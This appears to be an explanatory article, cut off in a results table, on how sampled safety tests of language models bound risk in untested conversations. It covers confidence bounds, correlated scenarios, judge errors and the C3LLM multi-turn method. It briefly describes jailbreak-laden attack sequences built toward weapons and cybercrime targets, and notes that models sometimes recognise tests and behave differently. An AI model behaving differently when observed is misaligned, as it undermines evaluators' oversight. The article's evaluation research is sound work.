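# How far safety risk estimates from sampled conversations hold for conversations that were never tested

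## What does a risk estimate from sampled conversations claim?

Developers of language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, test each model for harmful behaviour before they release it. They run a set of test conversations with the model, a person or another model marks each reply as harmful or acceptable, and a safety report gives the share of conversations that contained a harmful reply. Kaur (2026) observes in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* that regulators have begun to treat such evaluations as their main empirical basis for oversight. In *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks (standard test sets) and found that 166 rely mainly or wholly on a proportion of passes and failures.

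People who use the released model will have conversations that were never tested. Applying a result from the sample to those conversations requires assumptions, and we need a few definitions to state them.

### Conversations, failures and risk

*Conversational Complexity for Assessing Risk in Large Language Models* (Burden, Cebrian and Hernandez-Orallo, 2024) defines a conversation as an alternating sequence of user messages and model replies that starts with the user: u₁, m₁, u₂, m₂ and so on up to uₙ, mₙ. The shortest conversation is one query (a single user message) and its reply. A failure is a conversation in which at least one reply counts as harmful under a stated rule, and the judge is the person or model that applies the rule. Judges often use a score and a cut-off. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) uses a judge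 model that scores replies from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.25, and counts scores of 0.75 and above as harmful. Lowering the cut-off to 0.5 could add failures even if the model stayed the same.

The test distribution, written Q, gives the probability of each conversation that the test might contain. The deployment distribution, written P, does the same for the conversations that the released model will have. Write J(m) = 1 when the judge marks reply m as harmful. The risk under Q is then

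R(Q) = Pr[ J(mᵢ) = 1 for at least one i ], for a conversation drawn at random from Q.

*How Catastrophic is Your LLM?* (Wang, Chaudhary and colleagues, 2025) aims to estimate a quantity of this form for conversations of a fixed length. R(P) has the same formula with P in place of Q. If testers draw n conversations independently from Q and find k failures, k/n estimates R(Q).

Both the user's messages and the model's replies vary by chance. The replies vary because a model normally picks its words at random from a range of likely ones. Angell and colleagues sent 313 harmful queries to the model Llama-3.1-8B. When the model took the likeliest word at every step, it gave a harmful reply to 1.6% of them. When they sampled 10,000 random replies per query, 74% of the queries drew at least one harmful reply. So a query that gets a harmless reply once may still have a small single-query risk, the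 probability that a randomly sampled reply to it is harmful. One reply per conversation is enough to estimate R(Q), which averages over the variation in both messages and replies, but it gives little information about which conversations account for the risk.

A risk estimate also depends on whether it counts replies or conversations. If each of five replies in a conversation had an independent 1% chance of being harmful, 4.9% of conversations would contain at least one harmful reply. Kaur cites the report on Anthropic's model Claude 2, for which testers sampled five replies to each of 328 prompts and reported harmful results for four prompts. Those figures give a rate per prompt, but readers can't calculate the rate per reply because the report doesn't include how many of the 1,640 replies were harmful.

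### Why the full space has no risk of its own

There are too many possible conversations to test them all. Wang and colleagues imagine a benchmark of 20 attack sequences with five queries each, or 100 queries in total. If any of the 100 queries can fill each of the five positions, there are 100⁵, or ten billion, possible sequences. Testing them all at one conversation per second would take about 317 years. Forbidding repeats only reduces the number to about nine billion. These counts include only the user's side of the conversation and assume that the user has only 100 possible messages to choose from.

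Wang and colleagues ask how probable a failure is, rather than whether any conversation makes the model fail. They argue that the space of conversations is so large that one can find a failure for any model, so the answer to the second question is always yes and doesn't help compare models. Calculating the probability of failure requires assigning weights to the conversations.

Suppose that 100 million of the ten billion sequences end in failure. If every sequence is equally likely, the risk is 1%. For the same model, the risk is zero for users who never send a failing sequence and 100% for an attacker who sends only failing sequences. The risk over "the full space" is therefore undefined until someone specifies a probability distribution over it. *BEAVER* (2025), which presents a verification tool for language models, defines its "distributional risk" relative to a stated distribution of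 prompts.

Equal weights don't describe how anyone behaves, because queries picked independently jump from subject to subject, which Wang and colleagues themselves call unrealistic. But a probability can be converted into a count of conversations only if the weights are equal. Wang and colleagues interpret a risk between 0.4 and 0.6 as meaning that at least 40% of the possible sequences can trigger a catastrophic reply, which holds if every sequence is equally likely. Otherwise, a handful of very likely sequences could account for the whole 0.4.

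A calculation by Yu and colleagues for Claude 3 Haiku shows how much the weights matter. The model refused 97.8% of self-harm requests on a benchmark, so about 2% got through. In WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations, about 5 in 10,000 queries are such requests. Multiplying the two rates gives roughly one unrefused self-harm request per 100,000 queries. This makes the large assumption that the benchmark's requests are typical of real ones, but the gap between 2% and one in 100,000 comes entirely from the change of distribution.

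P can be concrete. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026), a study done at OpenAI, used about 1.3 million de-identified ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. The conversations came only from users who allow OpenAI to use their data for improving models. The study also excluded temporary chats, enterprise customers, traffic from outside developers' software and every conversation with an attached file. Its failure rates are therefore rates for this subset of the real traffic.

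### Average, cumulative and worst-case risk

R(P) is an average: the chance that one conversation, picked at random from all those in deployment, is a failure. People often want to know something else, namely the chance that anything goes wrong in a day or a year of use. If N conversations are independent draws from P and p = R(P), the chance of at least one failure among them is

1 − (1 − p)ᴺ.

With p at one in a million, the numbers run as follows.

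| Conversations a day (N) | Expected failures a day (N × p) | Chance of at least one failure that day |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 1.0% |
| 100,000 | 0.1 | 9.5% |
| 1,000,000 | 1 | 63% |
| 10,000,000 | 10 | 99.995% |

While N × p is small, the two right-hand columns nearly agree, so N × p is a good approximation of the chance of at least one failure. At a million conversations, N × p is 1, which is the expected number of failures and no longer close to the chance of at least one. Angell and colleagues use the same figures for queries in a footnote and approximate the chance as 1. About 37% of days would have no failures, and 26% would have two or more. Over a week, the chance of at least one failure reaches 99.9%.

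Real services are larger still. OpenAI reported over a billion active users in July 2026, according to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users* (2026). If each user had one conversation, the same p would mean about a thousand failures.

The formula assumes that failures occur independently. If a trick for getting around a model's safeguards spreads online and thousands of people copy it on the same afternoon, failures can cluster on a few days even if the long-run average stays at one a day.

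Worst-case risk is the highest failure probability of any single conversation. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) calls this "worst-query risk" and distinguishes it from "aggregate risk", the chance that at least one reply is harmful. For n queries with single-query risks p₁ to pₙ, the worst-query risk is the largest of the pᵢ, and the aggregate risk is 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ).

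Two models can have the same average risk but very different worst-case risks. Suppose model A has a one-in-a-million chance of failing in every conversation, while model B always fails in one particular conversation out of a million and never in the rest. Both have the same average risk and a 63% chance of at least one failure in a million independent conversations. But the worst-case risk is one in a million for A and 100% for B. Anyone who learns which conversation makes B fail can repeat it, whereas an attacker would need about 700,000 tries for an even chance of making A fail. A random sample of ordinary size gives an estimate of the average risk but almost no information about which of the two models is being tested.

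Safety reports mix these quantities. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports an average for a fixed set of adversarial prompts, namely the proportion that the model refused. For attackers who adapt over several turns, it reports a cumulative measure, in which the model passes at a budget of n attempts only if it avoids unsafe assistance in all n.

### From 520 clean conversations to a claim about use

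Suppose a developer draws 520 conversations independently from Q and the judge finds no failures. The sample size follows Kaur, who uses 520 prompts because that is the size of AdvBench, a widely used public set of harmful requests. The observed failure rate is zero, but the risk R(Q) may still be above zero. The usual 95% upper bound on R(Q), computed by a method that is right in 95% of repeated samples, is about 0.57%. To get from the clean sample to a claim about harm in the model's actual use, the developer has to take four steps, any of which can fail even if the others hold.

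Statistical reasoning connects the sample to Q, the distribution the conversations were drawn from. It requires independent draws and a Q that somebody can describe. Testing more conversations from the same Q strengthens this step of the argument but no other. Many test sets are lists that researchers assembled by hand, with no stated process behind them. Q can still be defined as the list itself, with equal weight on each entry, but then the testers have covered all of Q and learned nothing about conversations off the list. For results from such lists, Yu and colleagues recommend terms like "observed frequency" rather than "probability".

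Applying a failure rate measured under Q to P requires an assumption about how the two are related. Kaur illustrates this with an extreme case in which all failures lie in a region that has almost no probability under Q and nearly all the probability under P. Testing will almost surely find no failures, but the released model will fail nearly every time. Nobody expects such a large gap in practice, but a test that finds no failures cannot rule it out. Q often differs from P by design. For example, OpenAI built one of its test sets around cases that its earlier models had handled badly, and warns that the error rates are "not representative of average production traffic".

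Applying a risk estimate to the model in use also assumes that it behaves like the model under test. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) counts the configuration as part of what a test measures. This includes the system prompt (standing instructions that come before the user's first message) and the temperature, which sets how random the replies are. OpenAI ran its content tests without the product's safeguards, which should make the tested system look worse than the one people use. But Williams and colleagues point out that models sometimes recognise a test and behave differently in it, which could make the system look safer than it is. Without knowing the size of each effect, we cannot tell whether the estimate is too high or too low.

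Measurement theory has names for these gaps. Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee (2026), in *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation*, use "external validity" for whether evidence extends to the people, settings and times of actual use. This covers the move from Q to P and from the tested model to the deployed one. "Construct validity" is whether a measurement means what people take it to mean. The US standards agency NIST makes the same distinction in its voluntary guidance on AI risk. The EU AI Act, which is binding, has a provision for high-risk systems on assumptions about what data measure and represent.

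The remaining step, from the judge's label to real harm, is a question of construct validity. Chouldechova and colleagues separate the judge from the criterion it stands in for, which we can think of as an expert's ruling on whether a reply breaks the stated policy. The judge may disagree with the expert, and the criterion itself may be poor. The paper's example is a rule that counts a reply as undesirable if it contains the word "hibiscus". Any judge could apply this rule without error, but it has nothing to do with safety.

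Even a sound rule leaves out how bad a failure is. Burden and colleagues write risk as the sum, over all possible outputs, of each output's probability times its harm score. They add that nobody can compute this sum in practice, because the space of users, conversations and outputs is too vast and often undefined. R(Q) replaces the harm score with 1 for every failure, so an insult and a working recipe for a nerve agent count the same if the rule covers both. Of the 210 benchmarks that Yu and colleagues reviewed, 36 distinguish levels of severity, and 14 of those give a principled reason for their levels.

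## How can a sample bound the risk of conversations that were never tested?

Wang and colleagues imagine a small benchmark with ten billion possible sequences of queries, and a test of 520 conversations covers almost none of them. The test can still bound R(Q), because the developer only needs to know the total probability of the failing conversations under Q, not which ones fail. Each random draw from Q has that probability of being a failure, however many conversations fail, so the bound doesn't depend on the number of possible conversations. For the same reason, pollsters question about as many people in a large country as in a small one.

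The result extends to untested conversations because each draw could have selected any of them, with the probability that Q assigns to it. The argument assumes that the draws are independent, and it applies only to conversations drawn from Q.

### The bound after a test without failures

Write p for R(Q). One draw avoids failure with probability 1 − p, and n independent draws all avoid it with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The larger p is, the less likely a clean test becomes. The one-sided 95% upper bound is the value of p at which a clean test would have had only a 5% chance:

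(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

For n = 520 this gives 0.57%, or about one in 174. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so n × p is close to −ln 0.05, which is 2.996. The bound is then roughly 3/n, a shortcut statisticians call the rule of three. For 520 conversations it gives 0.58%. *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026) credits a 1983 medical journal article by Hanley and Lippman-Hand with the classic discussion of the problem. They warned that observing no events doesn't justify concluding that the risk is zero.

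If the test does contain failures, the standard tool is the exact interval that Clopper and Pearson published in 1934. For k failures in n independent draws, the upper limit is the value of p that solves

Pr[ X ≤ k ] = α, where X is the number of failures in n draws with risk p,

and the lower limit solves Pr[ X ≥ k ] = α. A one-sided 95% bound uses α = 0.05. A two-sided 95% interval uses α = 0.025 at each end. With k = 0 the upper equation reduces to (1 − p)ⁿ = α, which is the formula above. One failure in 520 would raise the one-sided upper bound from 0.57% to 0.91%. Software finds the limits as quantiles of beta distributions: the upper one is the 1 − α quantile of Beta(k + 1, n − k), and the lower one is the α quantile of Beta(k, n − k + 1).

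Readers comparing two reports need to know whether each uses a one-sided bound or a two-sided interval. For 0 failures in 50 conversations, the one-sided 95% bound is 5.8%, but the two-sided 95% interval runs from 0 to 7.1%. The two-sided upper limit is higher because half of the 5% error is reserved for the lower end, which is zero here anyway. Wang and colleagues base their certificates for whole conversations on intervals of this kind.

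More familiar error bars don't work for tests that find no failures. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends that developers report a score plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, where the standard error of a pass rate s is √(s(1 − s)/n). This works for tests of ability, where models score 60% or 80%. But when a test finds no failures, s is 1, so the standard error is zero and the interval has no width.

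*Certifying LLM Agent Risks in Diverse Scenarios* (Zhang and Kang) uses bounds that also handle graded harm scores between 0 and 1. These bounds are much looser than Clopper-Pearson when a pass/fail test finds no failures. With 0 failures in 520 trials, the paper's version of Hoeffding's inequality gives an upper bound of 6.0% and the empirical Bernstein bound gives 2.4%, while Clopper-Pearson gives 0.57%.

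### What the 95% refers to

The 95% refers to how often the method gives a correct bound. If the true risk is above 0.57%, a test of 520 conversations has less than a 5% chance of finding no failures and leading the developer to announce a false bound of 0.57%. *COIN* (2025), a paper on question answering, includes a proof of the same property for tests with any number of failures. Whatever the true risk is, the upper limit falls below it in at most 5% of repeated samples.

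The 95% describes how often the method gives a correct bound over many tests, though people often read it as the probability that this model's risk is below 0.57%. Suppose 990 model versions have a risk of 1% and ten have a risk of 0.01%, and each is tested on its own 520 conversations. About five of the riskier versions will have no failures, as will nine or ten of the safer ones, so more than a third of the versions with no failures have a risk well above the stated bound. The method is still correct at least 95% of the time, because its upper limit is too low in only about 33 of the 1,000 tests. Calculating a probability for one particular model also requires an estimate of how likely the various risks were before the test.

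The bound also doesn't mean that further tests will find no failures, as *Two Conformal Constructions for Adaptive Within-Document AI-Text Screening* (2026) points out for a similar audit of software that detects AI-written text. A risk of 0.5% is compatible with 0 failures in 520 tests, but it would produce about five failures in the next 1,000 conversations.

The bound also does not hold separately for each part of Q. If 1% of the conversations in Q are about self-harm, the test will include about five of them. The model could fail in 57% of self-harm conversations and still have an overall risk of 0.57%, if it never failed in any others. A developer who wants a bound for that topic has to sample it separately.

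### How many tests rare failures require

A test that finds no failures is weak evidence against rare ones, because a model that has them will usually pass. If a model fails in a fraction p of conversations, the chance of finding no failures in n independently sampled conversations is (1 − p)ⁿ. Solving for n gives the number of conversations needed to bring this chance below 5%.

| True risk | Chance that 520 conversations show no failure | Conversations needed to bring that chance below 5% |
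|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.5% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 59% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 95% | 29,956 |
| 0.001% | 99.5% | 299,572 |
| 0.0001% | 99.95% | 2,995,731 |

A model that fails once in 1,000 conversations will pass a test of 520 conversations more often than not. The last row shows a one-in-a-million risk, which produces about one failure a day in a service with a million daily conversations. To rule out that risk, the developer would have to judge three days of that traffic and find no failures.

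The same arithmetic makes it hard to show that a rare failure exists. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) applied Clopper-Pearson intervals at the 99% level to replies from a language model. In one setting the sample contained no harmful reply, so the lower limit on the probability of a harmful reply was zero, a bound that holds for every model. Forecasting methods such as that of Jones and colleagues add assumptions about how rare failures relate to common ones, with the aim of estimating risks that the sample alone can't establish.

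Engineers who certify aircraft software met this limit decades ago. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered a system that may fail with a probability of one in a billion on a ten-hour flight, or about once every ten billion hours on average. Testers running a single copy would wait more than a million years on average for the first failure. With 10,000 copies running at once, they would still wait 114 years. Littlewood, in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, likewise concluded that the levels of reliability one can justify scientifically are "relatively modest".

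Chat models are easier to test than flight software because developers can run thousands of conversations at once and can tolerate more failures. But developers may be tempted to multiply small probabilities, a shortcut that Butler and Finelli examined. Suppose a model fails in one conversation in 1,000 and a separate filter misses one failure in 1,000. The combined risk is one in a million only if the filter misses the model's failures no more often than it missed the harmful replies used to test it.

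Aviation engineers hoped that programs written by separate teams would fail independently. Knight and Leveson ran 27 such programs on a million inputs and found that they failed together far more often than independent programs would. When failures are very rare, tests that show no joint failure can't establish that programs fail independently. In an example from Butler and Finelli, each program fails about once in 100,000 hours, and joint failures occur once in ten million hours. A hundred years of testing would most likely show no joint failure. Engineers who then assumed independence would underestimate the risk of joint failure by a factor of more than 300.

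### Kaur's boundary for informative tests

Kaur approaches the problem through belief: how much should a clean test change somebody's mind? Take two hypotheses, one that the risk is p and one that it is half of p. A clean test multiplies the odds on the higher risk by

Λ = [ (1 − p) / (1 − p/2) ]ⁿ.

With n = 520 and p = 1%, Λ is 0.073, so someone who gave the two hypotheses equal chances before the test should now give the higher risk a chance of about 7%. With p = 0.1%, Λ is 0.77, and the chance falls only from 50% to 44%.

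Kaur counts a clean test as informative if it cuts the odds to a chosen fraction τ or below. Let r be the lower risk divided by the higher one (0.5 in this example), and let N_max be the largest number of conversations that the developer can afford to test. For small p, ln Λ is about −n × p × (1 − r), so no affordable clean test reaches τ if p is below about

p_min = −ln τ / ( N_max × (1 − r) ).

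With 100,000 conversations, r = 0.5 and τ = 0.5, the boundary is 0.0014%, or about one in 72,000. Kaur argues that for harms rarer than this, developers should look for other kinds of evidence instead of asking for larger benchmarks.

Kaur acknowledges that the mathematics is elementary, and the boundary depends heavily on the inputs. The budget of 100,000 conversations is an assumption. Williams and colleagues worked with about 1.3 million, and a clean test of that size would move the boundary to roughly one in 940,000. The choice of r matters less. Even if the alternative is a model that never fails, the boundary for 100,000 conversations only drops by half, to one in 144,000. Kaur bases τ on how bad each kind of error is. If releasing an unsafe model is 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay, and the odds start out even, τ should be 0.01. Reaching that value takes 915 clean conversations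 at p = 1% and 92,097 at p = 0.01%.

The derivation also assumes approximately independent trials and a fixed rule for what counts as harmful. A stricter rule that includes borderline replies makes failures more common and can raise their rate above the boundary, but the result then covers borderline replies too. The argument applies to tests that do not distinguish well between safe and unsafe models. Kaur gives a hypothetical attack campaign that succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones. One failed campaign would give as much evidence of safety as about 4,400 clean prompts at p = 0.1%. Each campaign counts as a single trial, however many messages the attacker sends.

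The Clopper-Pearson bound remains valid below the boundary. After 100,000 conversations with no failures, a developer can still state that the risk is under 0.003%, but the test gives little help in deciding whether it is, say, one in 200,000 or one in 400,000.

Above the boundary, a sample can be reassuring even if it contains a failure. If the risk is either 1% or 0.5%, one failure in 520 conversations cuts the odds that it is 1% about sevenfold, because we would expect about five failures at that rate.

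### Correlated conversations

Testers often write a set of scenarios, such as one where a user wants help forging a prescription, and generate several conversations from each. Statisticians call this two-stage sampling because the tester first draws a scenario, then draws conversations within it. Conversations from the same scenario tend to pass or fail together, so ten from one scenario contain less information than ten from different scenarios.

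Let m be the number of conversations per scenario and ρ the correlation between the outcomes of two conversations from the same scenario. The variance of the estimated failure rate is larger than it would be for independent conversations by a factor called the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ.

The effective sample size is n divided by the design effect. It is the number of independent conversations that would give as much information as the n sampled ones. The table assumes 52 scenarios with ten conversations each, and no failures in any of the 520 conversations.

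| Correlation ρ | Design effect | Effective sample size | 95% upper bound on R(Q) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 520 | 0.57% |
| 0.1 | 1.9 | 274 | 0.82% |
| 0.5 | 5.5 | 95 | 2.0% |
| 1 | 10 | 52 | 5.6% |

The bounds in the last column of the table come from a beta-binomial model, in which each scenario has its own failure rate and the rates follow a beta distribution. Kaur suggests this model and advises against putting the effective sample size into the Clopper-Pearson formula, because that formula requires a whole number of independent trials. At ρ = 0.1, the cruder substitution would have given 1.1% instead of 0.82%.

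If a test finds no failures, all 520 outcomes are the same, so the data contain no information about ρ. The developer then has to take a value from earlier tests in which failures did occur, or assume the worst and count each scenario as one trial, which gives a bound of 5.6%. This bound needs no model of the correlation as long as the scenarios are independent, but it is ten times as high as the bound for independent conversations.

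Adding more conversations to the same scenarios helps only up to a point. In the notation used here, Miller splits the variance of the estimated rate over S scenarios into two parts:

variance = ( V_between + V_within / m ) / S.

V_between measures how much failure rates differ between scenarios, and V_within measures the randomness within a scenario. Raising m, the number of conversations per scenario, shrinks only the V_within term, while adding scenarios shrinks both. In Miller's worked example with test questions, sampling two answers per question cuts the variance by a third and sampling four cuts it by half, but no number of answers can cut it by more than two thirds. For a fixed number of conversations, running one per scenario gives the lowest variance, though writing 520 scenarios takes more work than writing 52.

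Miller also measured the effect on real ability tests. In DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 groups of text, standard errors that allow for the grouping were 3.05 times the naive ones. The design effect was therefore about 9.3, so the questions carried as much information as roughly 1,000 independent ones. On another reading test, RACE-H, the ratio was only 1.10. Nobody can tell in advance which of these tests a set of safety conversations will resemble. The calculation is easy, and the software library *evalci* (2026) automates it for language-model tests. When a test finds no failures, however, the corrected standard error is zero, like the naive one.

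Conversations can also be correlated without explicit scenarios. *Two Conformal Constructions for Adaptive Within-Document AI-Text Screening* warns that shared authorship or a shared "prompt lineage" can break the independence assumption. If one person wrote all 520 opening messages, or one model paraphrased them from 20 originals, the developer should treat them as clusters.

Repeated replies to one prompt also form a cluster. In Anthropic's test of Claude 2, with five replies to each of 328 prompts, four prompts had harmful results. If we treat the prompts as the independent units, the rate is 1.2%, and Kaur calculates a 95% interval from 0.33% to 3.09%. It would be wrong to divide the four by all 1,640 replies, because the four are prompts rather than replies and the replies aren't independent. Doing so would give a rate of 0.24%, with an upper limit of about 0.62%.

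Anthropic reports that about half of the sampled replies were affected for one of the four prompts. Without using that figure, the number of harmful replies could be anywhere from four to 20 if one harmful reply was enough for a prompt to count. The rate per reply in this sample would then be between 0.24% and 1.2%, before allowing for sampling error.

### Errors by the judge

A test counts the conversations that the judge flags, which may differ from the ones that are really failures. Let t be the share of failures that the judge flags and f the share of harmless conversations that it flags by mistake. The flagged share F is then

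F = t × R(Q) + f × (1 − R(Q)),

and solving for the risk gives

R(Q) = (F − f) / (t − f).

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978, and *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) states it in this form for failure rates. The correction requires that t and f differ, as the derivation in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) shows. If they are equal, the judge flags harmful and harmless conversations at the same rate and provides no information about R(Q).

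Suppose the judge catches 80% of failures and never raises a false alarm. If it flags none of 520 independent conversations, the 95% upper bound on F is 0.57%, and the bound on R(Q) is 0.57% / 0.8 = 0.72%. The increase is modest, but the calculation assumes that the 80% is known.

In practice the developer has to estimate t, the share of failures the judge catches. Suppose people collected 50 failures and the judge caught 40. With an error level of 2.5%, the lower limit for t is 66%. Using the other 2.5% for the flagged share raises that share's upper bound to 0.71%, and dividing by 0.66 gives a bound on R(Q) of about 1.1%. This is nearly double the original 0.57% because of the uncertainty about the judge.

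False alarms have the opposite effect, and when failures are rare, they can far outnumber the real failures that the judge flags. With a true risk of 0.1%, t = 80% and f = 1%, the judge would flag 1.08% of conversations, and about 93% of the flags would be wrong. People can correct this with little work by rereading every flagged conversation. Finding the misses takes much more work, because in this example only about one in 5,000 of the conversations that pass the judge is a missed failure. So developers usually have to measure t on failures obtained in some other way, and then assume that the judge catches the same share of the failures in Q.

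Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, show that a correction for the judge's errors stays valid for a different set of conversations if the judge's error rates depend only on whether the reply is truly acceptable. They also provide an interval that includes the uncertainty from the human-labelled examples.

Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found cases where the condition fails badly. One judge model graded answers to biology exam questions from two other models. The correction divides by t − f, which was 0.38 for one model's answers and 0.09 for the other's. When the same error rates were applied to both models, the corrected comparison could favour the wrong model with high confidence. These were exam answers rather than harmful replies, but the result is a reason to check a judge's error rates measured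 on last year's model before reusing them for a new one.

Long conversations can add errors of their own. Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Catching One in Five*, studied a coffee brand's ordering chatbot in simulated conversations with five to nine user messages. An automatic gate passed all 100 conversations in one batch, but human reviewers confirmed 23 distinct defects in them. If we treated the gate as a perfect judge, 0 failures in 100 conversations would give an upper bound of 3.0%. But the gate caught none of the 23 defects, so the lower limit for t is zero, and the correction, which divides by that limit, gives no upper bound.

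Part of the cause was that the developers had connected the gate only to crashes and a few fixed checks, so it did not use the judge model's written comments, which often described the defects. But Zhang and colleagues also found that the automated judging did worst on defects visible only by comparing several turns, such as when the chatbot places an order without clear confirmation. Most of these were faults of service rather than safety, and a dedicated harm judge may do better. Even so, a value of t measured on single replies may be too high for whole conversations.

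In *Noisy but Valid*, Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026) turn the correction into a test of whether the failure rate is below a tolerance a. They convert the tolerance into a threshold for the flagged share, f + (t − f) × a, and lower it to allow for sampling error in the test and in the estimates of t and f. Their main illustration uses a tolerance of 25%, with 100 human-labelled and 10,000 judge-labelled examples. The method becomes demanding at the far lower tolerances that safety claims need.

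With a tolerance of 1%, and t = 80% and f = 1% estimated from 50 harmful and 100 harmless conversations, the allowance lowers the threshold from 1.79% to 0.15%. The judge would still mistakenly flag about 1% of conversations from a model that never fails, so that model would almost certainly not pass. The developer would need about 460 labelled harmless conversations to give it an even chance of passing. Feng and colleagues also show that, if the judge is poor enough, testers get better results by ignoring it and using only the small human-labelled set.

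Correlation and judge error can occur together. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), a study of reviews of scientific papers, handled both by simulation. In each of 10,000 rounds, it drew whole papers at random with replacement, redrew the judge's error rates, and applied the correction to the new sample. Developers could do the same with whole scenarios instead of papers. The method needs some flagged conversations, because redrawing from a sample that has none can never produce one.

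### Reporting the best of many tests

A 95% bound allows for a 5% chance of error in one test, but developers usually run many. Suppose a developer tests 20 versions of a model, each with a true risk of 0.6%, on separate samples of 520 conversations. Each version has a 4.4% chance of showing no failures, so the chance that at least one shows none is 59%. If the developer releases that version and reports only its result, readers will see a 95% upper bound of 0.57%, which is below the true risk.

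The simplest remedy is to divide the 5% among the tests. With 20 versions, each bound uses an error level of 0.25%, and a clean test of 520 conversations gives a bound of 1.15% instead of 0.57%. The chance that any of the 20 bounds is false is then at most 5%, even if all the versions faced the same conversations. To get back to 0.57%, the developer would have to double each sample to 1,040. *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (2026) also divides an error level among Clopper-Pearson limits, for AI agents that reuse a benchmark to choose among their own revisions. Alternatively, the developer can pick a version first and then test it on 520 new conversations. The ordinary bound then applies if the developer reports the final test whatever the result.

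When one test covers several harms, the upper bound on each harm's rate must be higher if all the bounds are to hold together. On its Transparency Hub, Anthropic describes about 4,100 simulated sessions with Claude Sonnet 5.5, which another AI model reviewed for eight kinds of misleading behaviour. If such a review of 4,100 independent sessions found no case of one kind, the 95% upper bound on that kind's rate would be 0.073%, ignoring errors by the reviewing model. For eight such bounds to hold together with 95% confidence, each would have to rise to 0.12%.

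Dividing the error level doesn't help once the developer has trained the model on the test conversations. The model may then behave well on those 520 because of that training, and they no longer work as random draws from Q. The developer also has to fix the sample size in advance. At a risk of 1%, about one in 186 batches of 520 conversations has no failures, so a developer who keeps drawing new batches will eventually get one. Testers who want to decide as they go whether to continue need a sequential method, which is designed to keep its error rate when they check the data repeatedly.

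## How is a probability distribution over whole conversations built and certified?

A Clopper-Pearson bound requires independent draws from a defined distribution. A developer can draw single queries at random from a long list, but drawing whole conversations requires a rule that assigns a probability to every possible sequence of messages. Wang and colleagues constructed such rules for their method, C3LLM, which produces an interval for a model's risk under each rule.

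Wang and colleagues presented C3LLM at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026 as an alternative to benchmarks that test a fixed list of attack conversations and may miss others that would succeed. The method uses only the model's replies, so outsiders can apply it to models whose internals are secret.

### From a harmful request to a graph of queries

Wang and colleagues took 28 requests about chemical and biological weapons and 40 about cybercrime from HarmBench, a public collection of harmful requests. Each request is the target of one scenario. People rarely open a conversation by asking for the target outright, so the method pairs each target with 100 milder, related queries.

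Three language models each named ten people or books connected with the target, then wrote five queries about each. For a target about explosives, a model might name Alfred Nobel and ask about his main contribution to history. After removing duplicates, Wang and colleagues picked 20 of the people or books at random, which left 100 queries per scenario.

An embedding model then turned each query into a vector. The cosine of the angle between two vectors measures how similar the queries are, and is 1 when the vectors point in the same direction. Wang and colleagues linked two queries if their similarity was between 0.4 and 0.8, which rules out links between unrelated queries and between near-duplicates. The result is a graph in which each query is a point and linked queries are neighbours.

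### Four ways to draw a conversation

A Markov process draws five different queries from the graph, in order. The probabilities for each step depend only on the current state. To rule out repeats, the state includes the queries already used as well as the current one. A walk along the graph's links can reach a query with no unused neighbours before it has five queries. Wang and colleagues exclude these short walks and rescale the probabilities of the remaining walks so that they add up to 1.

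They defined four versions of the process:

- **Random node.** Every unused query is equally likely at each step, whether or not it is linked to the one before. Each query also has a 20% chance of coming with a jailbreak, a text meant to get round the model's safeguards.
- **Graph path.** The process draws the last query from all 100 and walks backwards along the links, choosing each time among the unused neighbours with equal probability.
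- **Graph path with a harmful ending.** The walk is the same, but the last query must have a similarity between 0.4 and 0.8 to the harmful target.
- **Adaptive with rejection.** The process walks forwards and takes account of refusals. After an answer, it favours neighbours at least as similar to the target as the current query. After a refusal, it favours the less similar ones.

In the adaptive version, each favoured neighbour gets a weight of 2.5 and every other neighbour gets 1. Suppose the current query has ten unused neighbours, four of them closer to the target. If the model answers, the next query has a 10/16 chance (62.5%) of being one of those four. If the model refuses, the chance is 4/19 (about 21%).

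Wang and colleagues call each pairing of a scenario with a distribution a specification. For each specification, they drew 50 sequences of five queries and sent each sequence to the model as one conversation. OpenAI's GPT-4o judged the replies. A conversation counted as a failure if at least one reply revealed the scenario's harmful target; other kinds of harmful reply didn't count. From the number of failures in 50, they computed a two-sided 95% Clopper-Pearson interval for the probability of failure. With 68 scenarios and four distributions, they computed 272 intervals from 13,600 conversations per model.

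### Results by model and distribution

To summarise a category, Wang and colleagues took the median of the lower limits across its scenarios and the median of the upper limits.

| Distribution | DeepSeek-R1 | Mistral-Large | Llama-3.3-70B | gpt-oss-120b | Claude Sonnet 4 | Nova Premier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Chemical and biological** | | | | | | |
| Random node with jailbreaks | 0.554–0.821 | 0.554–0.821 | 0.212–0.488 | 0.028–0.205 | 0.001–0.106 | 0.005–0.137 |
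| Graph path | 0.221–0.498 | 0.318–0.607 | 0.116–0.359 | 0.072–0.291 | 0.001–0.106 | 0.001–0.106 |
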